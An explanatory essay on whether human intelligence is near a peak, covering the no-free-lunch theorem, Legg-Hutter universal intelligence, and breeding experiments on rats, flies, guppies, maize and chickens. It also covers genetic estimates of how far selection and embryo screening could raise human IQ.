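In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than we are at most other things. Kelly thinks every mind is a mixture of many abilities, and that the human mixture is a peculiar one suited to survival on this planet rather than a general one.

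Kelly also expects trade-offs between abilities. A Swiss army knife does many jobs, but none as well as a tool made for that job alone. He therefore expects machines to surpass us in many abilities, but no single machine to surpass us in all of them. After two centuries of industry, some machines can outrun or outlift anyone, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

Kelly then asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum intelligence. This fits badly with the rest of the essay, because intelligence can't have a single maximum if it isn't measured on a single scale. Each ability might have its own limit, but Kelly's examples of calculators and search engines show that people are far below the limit in arithmetic and memory.

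Some minds can also be ranked without a single scale. If one mind is at least as good as another at everything and better at some things, it ranks higher however the abilities are weighted. A breeder could aim for a population that surpassed humans in this way. That aim is clear enough, though Kelly's trade-offs are a reason to doubt that the breeder would achieve it.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) also denies that human intelligence is general. It argues that evolution specialised us for the tasks our ancestors' survival depended on, and that we feel general only because we can't perceive our blind spots. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the best chess player in history but is good only by human standards, since it is not hard to write a program that plays far better.

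This puts humans well below the peak, at least in chess. The paper, whose authors include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, recommends building specialised systems that quickly learn to outperform people at anything important. It therefore contradicts the idea that the human mind is general, but doesn't suggest that we are near a limit.

Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, have objected, much as Deutsch might, that a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little time, memory or data. They add that a system that spreads a fixed supply of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each.

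But a useful mind does not need to master infinitely many tasks, and its supply of energy can grow. The blog essay *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* points out that a brain also has to cope with metabolism, disease and the politics of its group, so a machine could give up many of the brain's abilities without losing any that matter for science. A machine could also contain a hundred specialised programs and another that chose between them. Each would work as well as it did alone, but the machine would need more memory and electricity. It would still do badly at a new problem that suited none of its programs.

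### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues support their case for specialisation with the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert, the computer scientist who proved the original versions, explains it in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). The theorem applies to search algorithms that test and score candidate solutions one at a time, use all the scores so far to choose the next candidate, and never test the same one twice. If every possible way of assigning scores to candidates is equally likely, all these algorithms perform equally well on average after the same number of tests.

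Suppose each of three designs either works or fails, so there are eight possible worlds. The first design a searcher tests works in four of them. In two others, the first fails and the second works. In one, only the third works, and in one, none do. No order of testing or rule for choosing the second test improves these numbers, because the result of the first test gives no information about the other designs.

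In worlds where the no-free-lunch theorem applies, a search that keeps the best designs does no better than one that keeps the worst. Evolution could not have worked there, because a parent's success would be no guide to its offspring's. It works in our world because similar designs usually perform similarly. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that the theorem applies to a set of equally likely problems exactly when any reshuffling of the scores among the candidates gives another problem in the set. Practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, reshuffling the heights of all the points on a map of Switzerland would not produce a map that looked like real terrain.

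A similar theorem, the one to which Towell appeals, covers learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates it with coin tosses in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, then even after a thousand heads in a row the chance of another is 50 percent. Laplace's rule of succession instead puts the chance of heads, after M heads and N tails, at:

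(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After a thousand heads, this gives 1001/1002, or 99.9 percent. The rule's estimate soon approaches the bias of any coin, but it can't capture a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, which a person would notice. Solomonoff induction would find any pattern that a short program could generate. Yudkowsky concludes that some methods are more general than others in a world with regularities, and that they lose little in a world without any.

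Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested whether different real problems share such regularities. They rearranged tables of data, including records of airline delays, into pictures and trained image-recognition neural networks on them. The networks learned to make useful predictions even though the tables had no spatial structure. Almost all of the data sets that the no-free-lunch theorem averages over are too irregular to compress, but real ones compress well, so a learner biased toward simple explanations can succeed in many fields.

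Wolpert warns that someone who recommends an algorithm has to show that it suits the problems that actually occur, not only that those problems differ from the theorem's average. For example, *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that some algorithms do better than others if simple problems are more likely, but that condition is an assumption about the world. A breeder makes the weaker assumption that future problems will resemble the ones in the tests. The theorem also treats an octopus, a chimpanzee and a person alike, so it can't show how close any of them is to a peak of intelligence.

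### Brains and the cultures around them

Another version of the objection attributes human achievement to culture and cooperation. In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the 2017 essay Yudkowsky was replying to, François Chollet argued that a brain is only one part of a larger system. As evidence, he noted that children who grow up in the wild do not acquire language, that a gifted person 10,000 years ago never learned to read and probably knew fewer than 5,000 words, and that people with extremely high IQs do not take over the world. Chollet expected civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI, and he thought such an AI would be no more able than any of us to build its successor alone.

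A February 2026 article in The Conversation goes further and calls it a category error to compare AI with individual people, because human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. The article describes AI systems as working in isolation, but people already run them in teams that divide work and check one another's results, so cooperation does not separate humans from machines as sharply as the article suggests.

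Human intelligence requires both a human brain and a culture. Children who grow up without a culture don't develop it, and none of the chimpanzees that psychologists raised in human homes learned to hold a conversation. Yudkowsky asks why Chollet's argument wouldn't also prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees, since chimpanzees depend on their bodies and surroundings as much as we do.

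MIRI's reply also explains why the lives of geniuses are a poor guide to what a much better brain could do. Sexual reproduction mixes genes in every generation, so no individual is born with complicated mental machinery that the rest of the species lacks. If an adaptation needs ten parts and half the population has each part, only about one person in a thousand will have all ten. A breeder could make the parts more common, provided each was of some use by itself. Once 95 percent of the population had each part, 60 percent would have all ten.

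Yudkowsky's best example against the need for culture is AlphaGo Zero, which played Go against itself for three days and surpassed the knowledge people had built up over many generations. However, Go has exact rules and a computer can play a game very quickly, whereas no one can learn medicine through self-play. Yudkowsky also cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who had coordinated their moves online with the help of four chess masters. One game is slight evidence, but it shows that a large group working together doesn't automatically think better than one person.

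The social argument mainly affects how the breeder should raise and select the animals. Animals raised alone in bare cages would be a poor population in which to look for intelligence, so the breeder should give the animals teachers, books and company, and could even choose parents from the groups that solved the most problems together. Better brains would still be useful, since a population that learned faster would get more out of its culture and add more to it.

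### Selecting for particular abilities

Chalmers shows that the argument for an intelligence explosion does not need a general intelligence. It can start from any ability, G, as long as people can build a machine with more of it than they have, and machines with more G can create machines with proportionately more of it. Programming is a plausible example. If people wrote a program 10 percent better at programming than they were, and each program wrote a successor at least 10 percent better than itself, the forty-ninth program would be more than a hundred times as good as the people, even if the pattern stopped there.

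Most people care less about programming ability, G, than about some other ability, H, such as scientific reasoning. Chalmers therefore adds a second condition, that a large enough increase in G will bring any desired level of H. He leaves open which abilities would meet this condition, and suspects that wisdom might be less closely correlated with G than calculation is. But a machine that was excellent at programming and poor at science might still write a program that was good at science.

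The breeder needs neither condition, because the fitness function can reward H directly. It could also rank candidates by their total score on fifty tests, from proofs to recognising faces. Kelly could fairly call the choice of tests arbitrary, but if the population outperformed people on all fifty, the objection that intelligence has no single scale would hardly diminish the achievement.

### Whether abilities rise together

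Selecting for fifty abilities is much easier if they tend to rise together. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and later researchers have found the same in many populations. They summarise this pattern with g, the weighted average of the test scores that captures as much of the variation between people as any single number can. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that g typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation.

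Scores on different tests can correlate without any general ability behind them, although Spearman took g for a kind of mental energy. Suppose the brain has 100 elementary processes that vary independently, and each test draws equally on 60 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share 36 processes on average, which gives a correlation of 36/60, or 0.6. The breeder can benefit from this correlation whatever its cause, because selecting on one test would also improve more than half of the processes behind the other.

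Selecting for one mental ability won't improve the others if scores on different tests are correlated only because well-fed children with good teachers do better at everything. Parents can't pass those advantages on through their genes, and rats bred to run one maze well may be no better at other problems.

The positive correlations between mental abilities, which the essay on organic lunches treats as evidence against strong trade-offs, are weaker evidence than they look. People with bigger houses tend to have more expensive cars, even though nobody can spend the same money on both. Similarly, healthier brains could be better at everything even if any brain had to give up some memory to gain attention. A breeder might make rapid progress at first, mostly by improving health, and meet the trade-offs only later.

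Scores on different tests correlate even more strongly among AI models than among people. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found that one factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variation in test results among 591 language models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for 156 models. Krakauer found 90 percent for 19 models on five tests.

However, Krakauer gives several reasons to interpret these figures differently from human ones. Later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, and companies train their models on much of the same text and aim at the same well-known tests. When Krakauer removed the effect of general improvement over time, the 90 percent fell to 77 percent.

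On a set of four tests, the factor's share also fell from 92 percent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 percent after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. Krakauer takes this as a sign that AI abilities are becoming more diverse. But the later figure comes from only four models, and some of the tests had become so easy that they showed few differences between the best models.

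Correlations like these hold within a particular population of minds, and a different method of producing minds could remove them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else. Breeding animals for one ability may therefore improve others too, but a programmer searching over all possible programs should expect to get only what the tests reward.

### A score for any agent

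The Legg-Hutter score combines all abilities into one number, and nobody has to choose the tests by hand. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- **π** is the agent, a rule that chooses each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
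- **μ** is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. It could be a game of chess or a series of coin tosses.
- **E** is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could calculate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
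- **Υ(π)** is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight. If one environment takes 3 bits to describe and another takes 10, their weights are 1/8 and 1/1024. A specialist that earns the full reward in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores 1/1024. An agent that earns half the reward in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores 1/16, 64 times as much. Deep Blue would score very low for the same reason.

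Legg and Hutter point out that the unequal weights also put the formula outside the scope of the no-free-lunch theorem. The formula still depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, which affects the length of a program. Changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents, although Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly intelligent ones.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because finding K(μ) requires ruling out every shorter program as a description of the environment. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify all of them in advance. A programmer could estimate the score by testing agents on a random sample of environments and replacing K with a measure that also counts how long a program takes to run, and could then use the estimate as a fitness function.

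Selecting for Legg and Hutter's measure might not select for what most people mean by intelligence. The measure gives most of the weight to the simplest environments, and Legg and Hutter suggest that humans, whose brains are largely devoted to processing sensory information, might not score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms. A breeder who wanted better scientists would do better to test the candidates on scientific problems, even though another breeder might choose different problems.

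## What happened when animals were bred for learning or brain size

Biologists have tried small versions of the breeder's experiment. They bred rats for running a maze, fruit flies for remembering which food was bitter, and guppies for brain size, then tested what else had changed in the descendants. None of these experiments selected for intelligence in general.

### The maze-bright rats

In the 1920s the psychologist Robert Tryon began running hungry rats through a maze with 17 junctions and food at the end. Over 19 runs, the best of the 142 rats made fewer than 10 wrong turns and the worst made more than 200. Tryon mated the best with the best and the worst with the worst, then did the same with their offspring. By the seventh generation the two lines, which he called maze-bright and maze-dull, hardly overlapped.

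More than a dozen further generations of breeding widened the gap between the two lines of rats very little. This apparent ceiling may come from the maze test, which counted wrong turnings. The best of the original rats already made almost none, so the test could hardly have detected a much better rat.

In 1949 the psychologist L. V. Searle gave descendants of both lines a wider range of tests. The bright rats were keen on food, which had been Tryon's reward, but less keen to escape from water. In water mazes the dull rats did as well or better. The dull rats also seemed afraid of the mechanical parts of the apparatus. Searle found no evidence that the lines differed in a general capacity to learn.

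Selection improves each trait that raises the score in proportion to that trait's share of the inherited variation in scores. Suppose appetite and fear account for four-fifths of the inherited differences in errors, and learning ability, which varies independently, accounts for the rest. If one round of breeding cuts the average by ten errors, eight of them disappear because the rats are hungrier or calmer and two because they learn better, but the breeder sees only the total. Varying the rewards and the apparatus would help select for learning ability, because a hungry rat has no advantage when the reward is escape from cold water.

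Tryon's breeding may have changed memory a little. James McGaugh and colleagues reported in 1962 that descendants of the dull rats did worse than descendants of the bright ones when the runs were close together, but about as well when the runs were half an hour apart. The dull rats may have needed longer to store what they had learned.

Upbringing also affected performance. In 1958 Cooper and Zubek raised bright and dull rats from a different pair of lines in three kinds of cage. Among those raised in ordinary cages, the bright rats averaged 117 errors and the dull ones 164. Among those raised in cages full of ramps, tunnels and other objects, the bright rats averaged 111 and the dull ones 120. Among those raised in bare cages, both lines averaged about 170, so a breeder would have had almost no difference between them to select on.

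### Flies that remember a bad taste

Frédéric Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki selected for learning more directly in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies* (2002). They gave flies a choice of orange and pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. Some hours later they offered both jellies without quinine, and they bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the jelly that had not been bitter. They switched the quinine to the other fruit each generation, so flies that merely preferred one fruit gained no advantage in the long run.

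The experiment ran for 51 generations, and from about the fifteenth, the selected flies clearly avoided whichever jelly had been bitter. Carl Zimmer reported in The New York Times in 2008 that flies at the start of the experiment took many hours to learn the difference, while the selected flies took less than an hour. The selected flies also remembered for longer.

Unlike the improvement in Tryon's rats, the flies' improvement also extended beyond the original test. The flies did better with flavours that their ancestors had never met in the experiment, and Mery, Kawecki and colleagues later found that they were better at avoiding a smell that had been paired with a mechanical shock. Both tasks still involve linking a smell or taste with something unpleasant, so they test something much narrower than general intelligence.

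Better learning came with drawbacks. When Mery and Kawecki made larvae compete with another strain for scarce food, about half of the fast learners survived, compared with 80 percent of ordinary larvae. The weakness remained when they crossed the selected populations with one another to check for inbreeding. A 2008 study by Burger, Kawecki and colleagues found that the fast learners also lived 15 percent shorter lives than unselected flies, and that flies bred for long life were almost 40 percent worse at learning when young. An accident of breeding could explain either result alone, but probably not both.

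### Guppies with larger brains

In Sweden, Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and colleagues selected guppies for relative brain size, meaning brain weight compared with what is usual for a fish of the same length. *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) describes how they started three separate stocks, each with 75 breeding pairs. Nobody can weigh a living guppy's brain, so they let every pair have at least two broods and then killed and dissected the parents. In each stock they bred one line from the offspring of the 15 pairs with the largest relative brain size and another from the offspring of the 15 pairs with the smallest, never mating full siblings.

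This produced three large-brained and three small-brained lines. Chance can easily make one small population differ from another, but it is unlikely to produce a difference in the same direction in all three pairs. After two generations, brains in the large-brained lines were about 9 percent heavier than in the small-brained lines. By the fifth generation, the difference was 15.4 percent in females. Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes in overall number*, counted 11.9 percent more neurons in the larger brains.

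These figures compare two lines bred in opposite directions, so they overstate the gain over the ancestors. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2015) compared both lines with the original stock after three generations. In the large-brained lines, the brains of both sexes were only about 4 percent heavier than those of the original stock. In the small-brained lines, they were 8.1 percent lighter in males and 2.8 percent lighter in females. This comparison is also rough, because the original stock lived in crowded 100-litre tanks and the selected pairs lived in 3-litre ones.

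Chen and colleagues also looked for the genes responsible and found only one whose activity in the forebrain differed clearly between large- and small-brained adults. The gene helps control the growth of blood vessels, and zebrafish larvae grew smaller brains when the researchers partly blocked it. The speed of the change in brain size suggests that selection acted on variants already present in the stock rather than new mutations. It may also mean that the gains will soon run out, since a breeder can exhaust a few variants of large effect in a few generations.

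### Whether the large-brained guppies were smarter

The first learning test was about number. The researchers put a card with two symbols at one end of a tank and a card with four at the other, and always gave food beside the same number. During training, each of the two symbols was twice as large as each of the four, so the symbols covered the same total area on both cards. They then showed the cards without food and noted which way the fish swam first. Large-brained females chose correctly more often than small-brained ones, but the males of the two lines did not differ.

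The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe were unconvinced. Healy and Rowe (2006), in *A critique of comparative studies of brain size*, had already questioned what brain size means in comparisons between species. Healy and Rowe (2013), in *Costs and benefits of evolving a larger brain*, doubted that the guppy test showed better cognition. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, replied to each of their alternative explanations:

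- **Feeding:** small-brained fish might not have eaten during training, and so had no chance to learn where the food was. The researchers answered that the fish got no other food and all of them ate every day.
- **Hunger:** large-brained fish might have been more motivated because a large brain needs more energy. In a separate trial with 24 females, the large-brained ones were no more eager to eat.
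- **Preference:** large-brained fish might simply like four symbols better than two. Untrained fish from the same lines showed no significant preference.
- **Eyesight:** large-brained fish might have relied more on vision and small-brained ones on smell. The researchers answered that the parts of the brain had kept their proportions, which they would not expect after such a shift.

The answer about feeding is convincing, but the answers about hunger and preference are weaker, because a small trial can easily miss a real difference. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, later measured meals in 120 fish. Large-brained females ate 46.7 pellets per meal and small-brained females ate 37.4. The tanks varied so much that this 25 percent difference could be chance, but the result does not rule out a larger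 appetite in the large-brained females.

Experiments with other rewards and tasks answer Healy and Rowe better. In the 2014 study, 36 males had to swim through a maze to reach a female. After two weeks, large-brained males took 47 seconds on average and small-brained males took 86, although the two lines swim equally fast. The large-brained males also improved at a faster rate, but they had started somewhat slower, and the difference in improvement was no longer significant (P = 0.064) without the first day's data.

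In *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test*, Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020) tested 96 females from the seventh generation. Each fish learned to find food under a disc of one colour, red or yellow, and the researchers then switched the rewarded colour ten times. Both lines learned the first colour equally well, but the large-brained fish learned the new colour faster after each switch. They also made more mistakes on the first trial after a switch, apparently because they remembered the old colour better. More neurons had improved the fish's learning and memory but not their strategy, since neither line came to expect the switches and both got worse as the experiment went on.

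Selecting for the size of one part of the brain had a similar effect. Fong, Rogell and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid mosaic brain evolution under artificial selection for relative telencephalon size*, bred guppies for the size of the telencephalon, a part of the forebrain, and produced a difference of about 10 percent in four generations while the other regions stayed the same. Females from the enlarged lines had relatively larger telencephalons than females from 16 wild populations. Triki, Fong and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental expansion of relative telencephalon size improves the main executive function abilities*, tested 48 males. Those with the larger telencephalon adapted to a reversed colour rule more often (63 percent against 48), swam round a transparent barrier to reach food more often (37 against 32) and were better at remembering where an object had gone (60 against 49). They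 were not significantly better at learning the original colour rule.

Several tasks have now given similar results, so hunger or a preference for four symbols can't explain all of them. The gains are modest, though, and brain size is a poor guide to ability when comparing very different animals. According to the review *Inhibitory control in teleost fish*, ordinary guppies, whose brains weigh about 5 milligrams, did as well on the transparent-barrier task as most of the mammals and birds that other researchers had tested. A breeder who selected only for brain size could miss other traits that make a small brain capable.

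### What the larger brains cost

The larger brains helped females survive predators. Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, put 800 guppies in each of six artificial streams and added a pike cichlid, which hunts guppies in the wild. About 13 weeks later, 50.2 percent of the large-brained females were alive, compared with 43.6 percent of the small-brained females. Brain size made no difference to male survival, perhaps because large-brained males are more colourful and easier to see.

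Wild guppies, however, have not evolved these larger brains, which may be because of the disadvantages seen in the experiments. Compared with the small-brained lines, large-brained females had guts 8 percent smaller and males had guts 20 percent smaller. *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal costs of big brains*, in National Geographic, reports that large-brained fish had 19 percent fewer offspring. The feeding study found that large-brained females grew more slowly when young but reached the same adult size. In *Large brains, short life*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019) found that large-brained fish lived 1,044 days on average and small-brained fish 1,274. They also mention a weaker innate immune response in large-brained fish.

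A breeder who keeps the young of only 15 of 75 pairs can easily tolerate a 19 percent drop in offspring. The flies' larvae did poorly when food was scarce but would do much better with plenty. These animals had heritable variation that could improve their learning, and natural selection had left much of it unused. They were below a peak for learning, though they may have been at one for leaving descendants.

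The large-brained guppies in the lifespan study died sooner even though all the fish lived alone, with no predators and nearly as much food as they could eat. This hardly matters to someone breeding guppies, which reproduce within months. But in a species that spends decades learning, a life 18 percent shorter would waste some of the benefit of a better brain. A breeder of such a species might also have to select for long life, and the fly results suggest that the two aims would conflict.

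The drawbacks may also depend on how the brain grows. Fong and colleagues found no drop in offspring when they enlarged only the telencephalon, so improving the part that matters may do less harm than enlarging the whole brain. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped propose that large brains evolved through a trade-off with gut size, told National Geographic that other species may face different drawbacks. She wanted to see the experiment repeated in mammals such as mice.

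### How far selection has pushed other traits

No one has selected for learning or brain size for long, but plant and animal breeders have selected for simpler traits for much longer. In 1896, researchers at the University of Illinois began selecting maize for the oil in its kernels. Their 163 original ears averaged 4.7 percent oil, and the best had about 6 percent. After a hundred generations, the high-oil line averaged around 20 percent, more than three times that of the best original ear.

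Most of this required no new kind of gene. In *The genetic architecture of response to long-term artificial selection for oil concentration in the maize kernel*, Laurie and colleagues (2004) found about 50 stretches of DNA that each slightly affected oil content, and inferred that there were more. None of the original 163 ears was likely to have all the helpful variants, but selection could combine them over many generations. When researchers reversed selection in part of the high-oil line after 48 generations, its oil content fell, so the line still had useful variation.

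The high-oil plants are poor crops, with small kernels and low yields. The low-oil line hit a limit because oil content can't fall below zero. After almost 90 generations, its kernels contained very little oil and germinated badly, and the researchers stopped selecting it.

Chickens have changed even faster. Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised strains from 1957, 1978 and 2005 on the same feed. At eight weeks, the birds averaged 905, 1,808 and 4,202 grams respectively. If the standard deviation in 1957 was about 120 grams, the average 2005 bird is about 27 standard deviations above the 1957 average, far heavier than any bird a farmer could have found in the original flock.

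Chickens bred for fast growth have developed health problems. In a survey of British flocks by Knowles and colleagues (2008), more than a quarter of the birds walked badly at about 40 days old, and 3.3 percent could hardly walk. Fast-growing chickens are also prone to heart failure, and farmers have to restrict the food of breeding birds, which otherwise become too fat to reproduce well. Breeding companies have responded by selecting for leg health along with growth. A breeder of intelligent animals would probably have to do the same, selecting for other traits as they began to fail.

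Maize and chickens show that a population's existing genes, in new combinations, can produce individuals far beyond its current best. But oil and meat are quantities of a substance, and a plant can make more oil without coordinating it with much else. Thinking, like running, depends on many parts working together. Mark Denny's *Limits to running speed in dogs, horses and humans* (2008) found that winners of the main American horse races had stopped getting faster decades earlier, despite continued breeding. Sharman and Wilson (2015) examined British races over more distances and found that horses were still improving, especially in sprints. Either way, racehorses have gained far less than chickens. If intelligence responds to selection as speed does, the breeder's population might surpass its ancestors only modestly.

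We can't tell from the learning experiments which trait intelligence resembles, because they were too short. The large-brained guppies' brains grew about 4 percent larger than their ancestors' in three generations. At that rate, they would take 73 generations to reach 2.6 times the original size, the increase that Hofman's model allows for humans. Boussard and colleagues tested fish from only the seventh generation. Chimpanzees would be more informative, but each generation takes about 25 years, so 73 generations would take about 1,800 years.

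## How far genetic selection could raise human intelligence

Geneticists can study how people would respond to selection without a breeding experiment. They have compared the DNA and test scores of hundreds of thousands of volunteers to estimate how much useful genetic variation people already carry and how quickly selection could exploit it. These estimates concern differences between individuals, and high heritability within a group does not show that a difference between two groups is genetic.

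### Ten thousand coin tosses

People differ at thousands of places in the genome where one version goes with very slightly higher intelligence than the other. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, the physicist Hsu (2014) puts the number at roughly 10,000.

Suppose that inheriting each favourable version were like tossing heads with a fair coin. Someone who tosses 10,000 coins gets 5,000 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The luckiest of the 100 billion or so people who have ever lived would get about 5,340, and so would still lack about 4,660 favourable versions. The chance of getting heads every time is one in 2^10,000, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Ordinary reproduction will never produce such a person by luck, but a breeder can add a few more favourable versions in every generation, much as maize breeders brought together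 variants that no original ear had combined.

Hsu assumes that N genetic variants affect intelligence and that their effects add up. One standard deviation of intelligence then corresponds to about √N extra favourable versions, or 100 when N is 10,000. The mathematician John von Neumann might have been six standard deviations above average, with about 600 extra favourable versions. Someone with nearly all the favourable versions could be about 100 standard deviations above average. Hsu therefore thinks existing variants could produce people as far beyond von Neumann as he was beyond a normal person.

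The figure of 100 does not account for how common each version is, and it is too high if the unfavourable versions are mostly rare, as Hsu believes. In another of Hsu's examples, each unfavourable version has a frequency of 10 percent. The average person then has 1,000 of them, with a standard deviation of about 30. Removing them all would raise intelligence by 1,000/30, or about 33 standard deviations. Von Neumann would have had about 820 of them.

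The number of variants is also uncertain. Hsu looked for extra genetic differences between people whose scores were further apart, and found about 40 for each standard deviation. The random error was between 50 and 100, so the result mainly suggests that the true number of variants is not much above 10,000. But the conclusion would hold even with 1,000 variants, because the same calculation would give about 11 standard deviations, more than anyone has reached.

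### Whether the effects keep adding up

Hsu's main evidence that the effects of gene variants on intelligence mostly add up comes from relatives. The IQs of identical twins who grew up apart correlate at 0.77, and those of ordinary siblings who grew up apart correlate at 0.38. Siblings share about half of the variants that differ between people, and their correlation is about half that of identical twins. If intelligence depended mostly on special combinations of variants, siblings would be much less alike, because a child rarely inherits a whole combination. The samples were small, with 87 pairs of twins and 144 pairs of siblings. There is also supporting evidence from cattle, since breeders successfully predict milk yield by adding up small genetic effects.

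All of this evidence comes from people and cows within the existing range of variation. Hsu's hypothetical person would be far outside that range, where departures from simple addition of genetic effects could matter a great deal, even though they hardly matter among ordinary people.

Height shows the problem with assuming that the effects of genetic variants keep adding up. Hsu's data suggest that about as many variants affect height as affect intelligence. Height has a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, so a gain of 33 standard deviations would produce people four metres tall. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, reached 2.72 metres because of an overactive pituitary gland, needed leg braces to walk and died at 22. A four-metre human body would probably not work, so the effects on height must stop adding up at some point, and the limits on the brain's wiring suggest that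 the same is true of intelligence.

Some points support Hsu, however. If the unfavourable versions are rare, a person with none of them would have the usual version at every site. Any two of these usual versions already work together in about four people out of five, so the combination is less unusual than it sounds. Breeding has also taken broiler chickens about 27 standard deviations above their ancestors' average weight, although their legs and hearts suffered. And a quarter of the 33 standard deviations would be enough to surpass everyone who has ever lived.

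A gain of 33 standard deviations would be about 500 IQ points, but no test could measure it, because an IQ score ranks a person against other people and there would be nobody to rank such a person against. Hsu's arithmetic is best read as evidence that selection will not soon run out of genetic variants, but it does not estimate what a mind with all of them could do.

### Harmful mutations

Some unfavourable versions are mutations that damage a gene or delete a stretch of DNA. According to *Non-invasive prenatal testing for ‘non-medical’ traits*, a review of the ethics of such tests, one small deletion on chromosome 15 lowers IQ by 4.3 points on average. Chia-Yen Chen and colleagues examined the genes of 485,930 adults and found eight genes in which rare mutations had large effects on cognitive function (*The impact of rare protein-coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function*, 2023).

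Every child has several dozen mutations that neither parent carried. Most do nothing, and natural selection quickly removes the most harmful. Slightly harmful ones can persist for many generations, so everybody carries some. A breeder could raise intelligence by removing them, without waiting for new genes to appear.

This evidence also fits the view that the human brain is at a local peak. According to the writer Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, rare variants can do a lot of damage, but nobody has found one that raises IQ by several points. One would expect this at a local peak. Individual people would be below the peak because of the mutations they carry, and selection could raise a population to it, but going further would take a different design.

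So the human design could be at a local peak of intelligence even if almost everyone falls short of it. How far short the average person falls would depend on the combined effect of all the genetic repairs. Even the largest known repairs would each raise a population's average IQ by far less than a point, because so few people need them.

### What ancient DNA adds

Natural selection may have favoured some of these variants until quite recently. In *Pervasive findings of directional selection* (2024), Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues compared DNA from 8,433 people who lived in western Eurasia during the past 14,000 years with DNA from 6,510 living people. Variants that are now associated with higher test scores, higher incomes and more years of schooling had become more common over time.

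The data behind this trend can't support some commentators' claim that average IQ rose from about 70 to 100 in 9,000 years. Researchers measured the variants' effects in people who had gone to modern schools, and nobody knows what the variants did in early farmers. They might have spread because they improved health or changed behaviour in ways that had little to do with problem-solving. If the trend is real, it counts against the idea that selection had used up the available variation by the time farming began.

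### The best of ten embryos

In the early twentieth century, several governments forcibly sterilised people in the hope of making later generations more intelligent. Most present-day estimates of how far selection could raise intelligence concern a different procedure, in which parents having IVF choose among their own embryos. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, observe that most ethicists are deeply troubled by the idea of choosing embryos for intelligence.

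A clinic selecting embryos for intelligence would read the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and calculate a polygenic score, a prediction that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated the gain from a perfectly accurate score. They assumed that the genetic differences among a couple's possible children have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. A heritability of 0.5 would give this figure, because about half of a population's genetic variance lies between children of the same parents, and √(0.5 × 0.5) × 15 = 7.5.

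| Selection | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |

*Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, compares a gain of 11.5 IQ points to the difference between a clerical and a professional job. Selecting from a thousand embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain, because extreme values are rare.

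Real scores are far from perfect. A score that explains 10 percent of the variation in intelligence correlates with it at √0.10, or 0.32, so its predictions have a standard deviation of 0.32 × 15, or about 4.7 points, in the population. Genetic variance among siblings is half as large, so the standard deviation of their predictions is 4.7/√2, or about 3.4 points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain is 1.54 × 3.4, or about 5 points.

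This is less than the 7.5 points that the breeder in the first example gained, without any knowledge of DNA, by letting only the top 38 percent of the population reproduce. The breeder could use all the heritable differences in a population, while a couple can use only the differences between their own embryos that the score detects.

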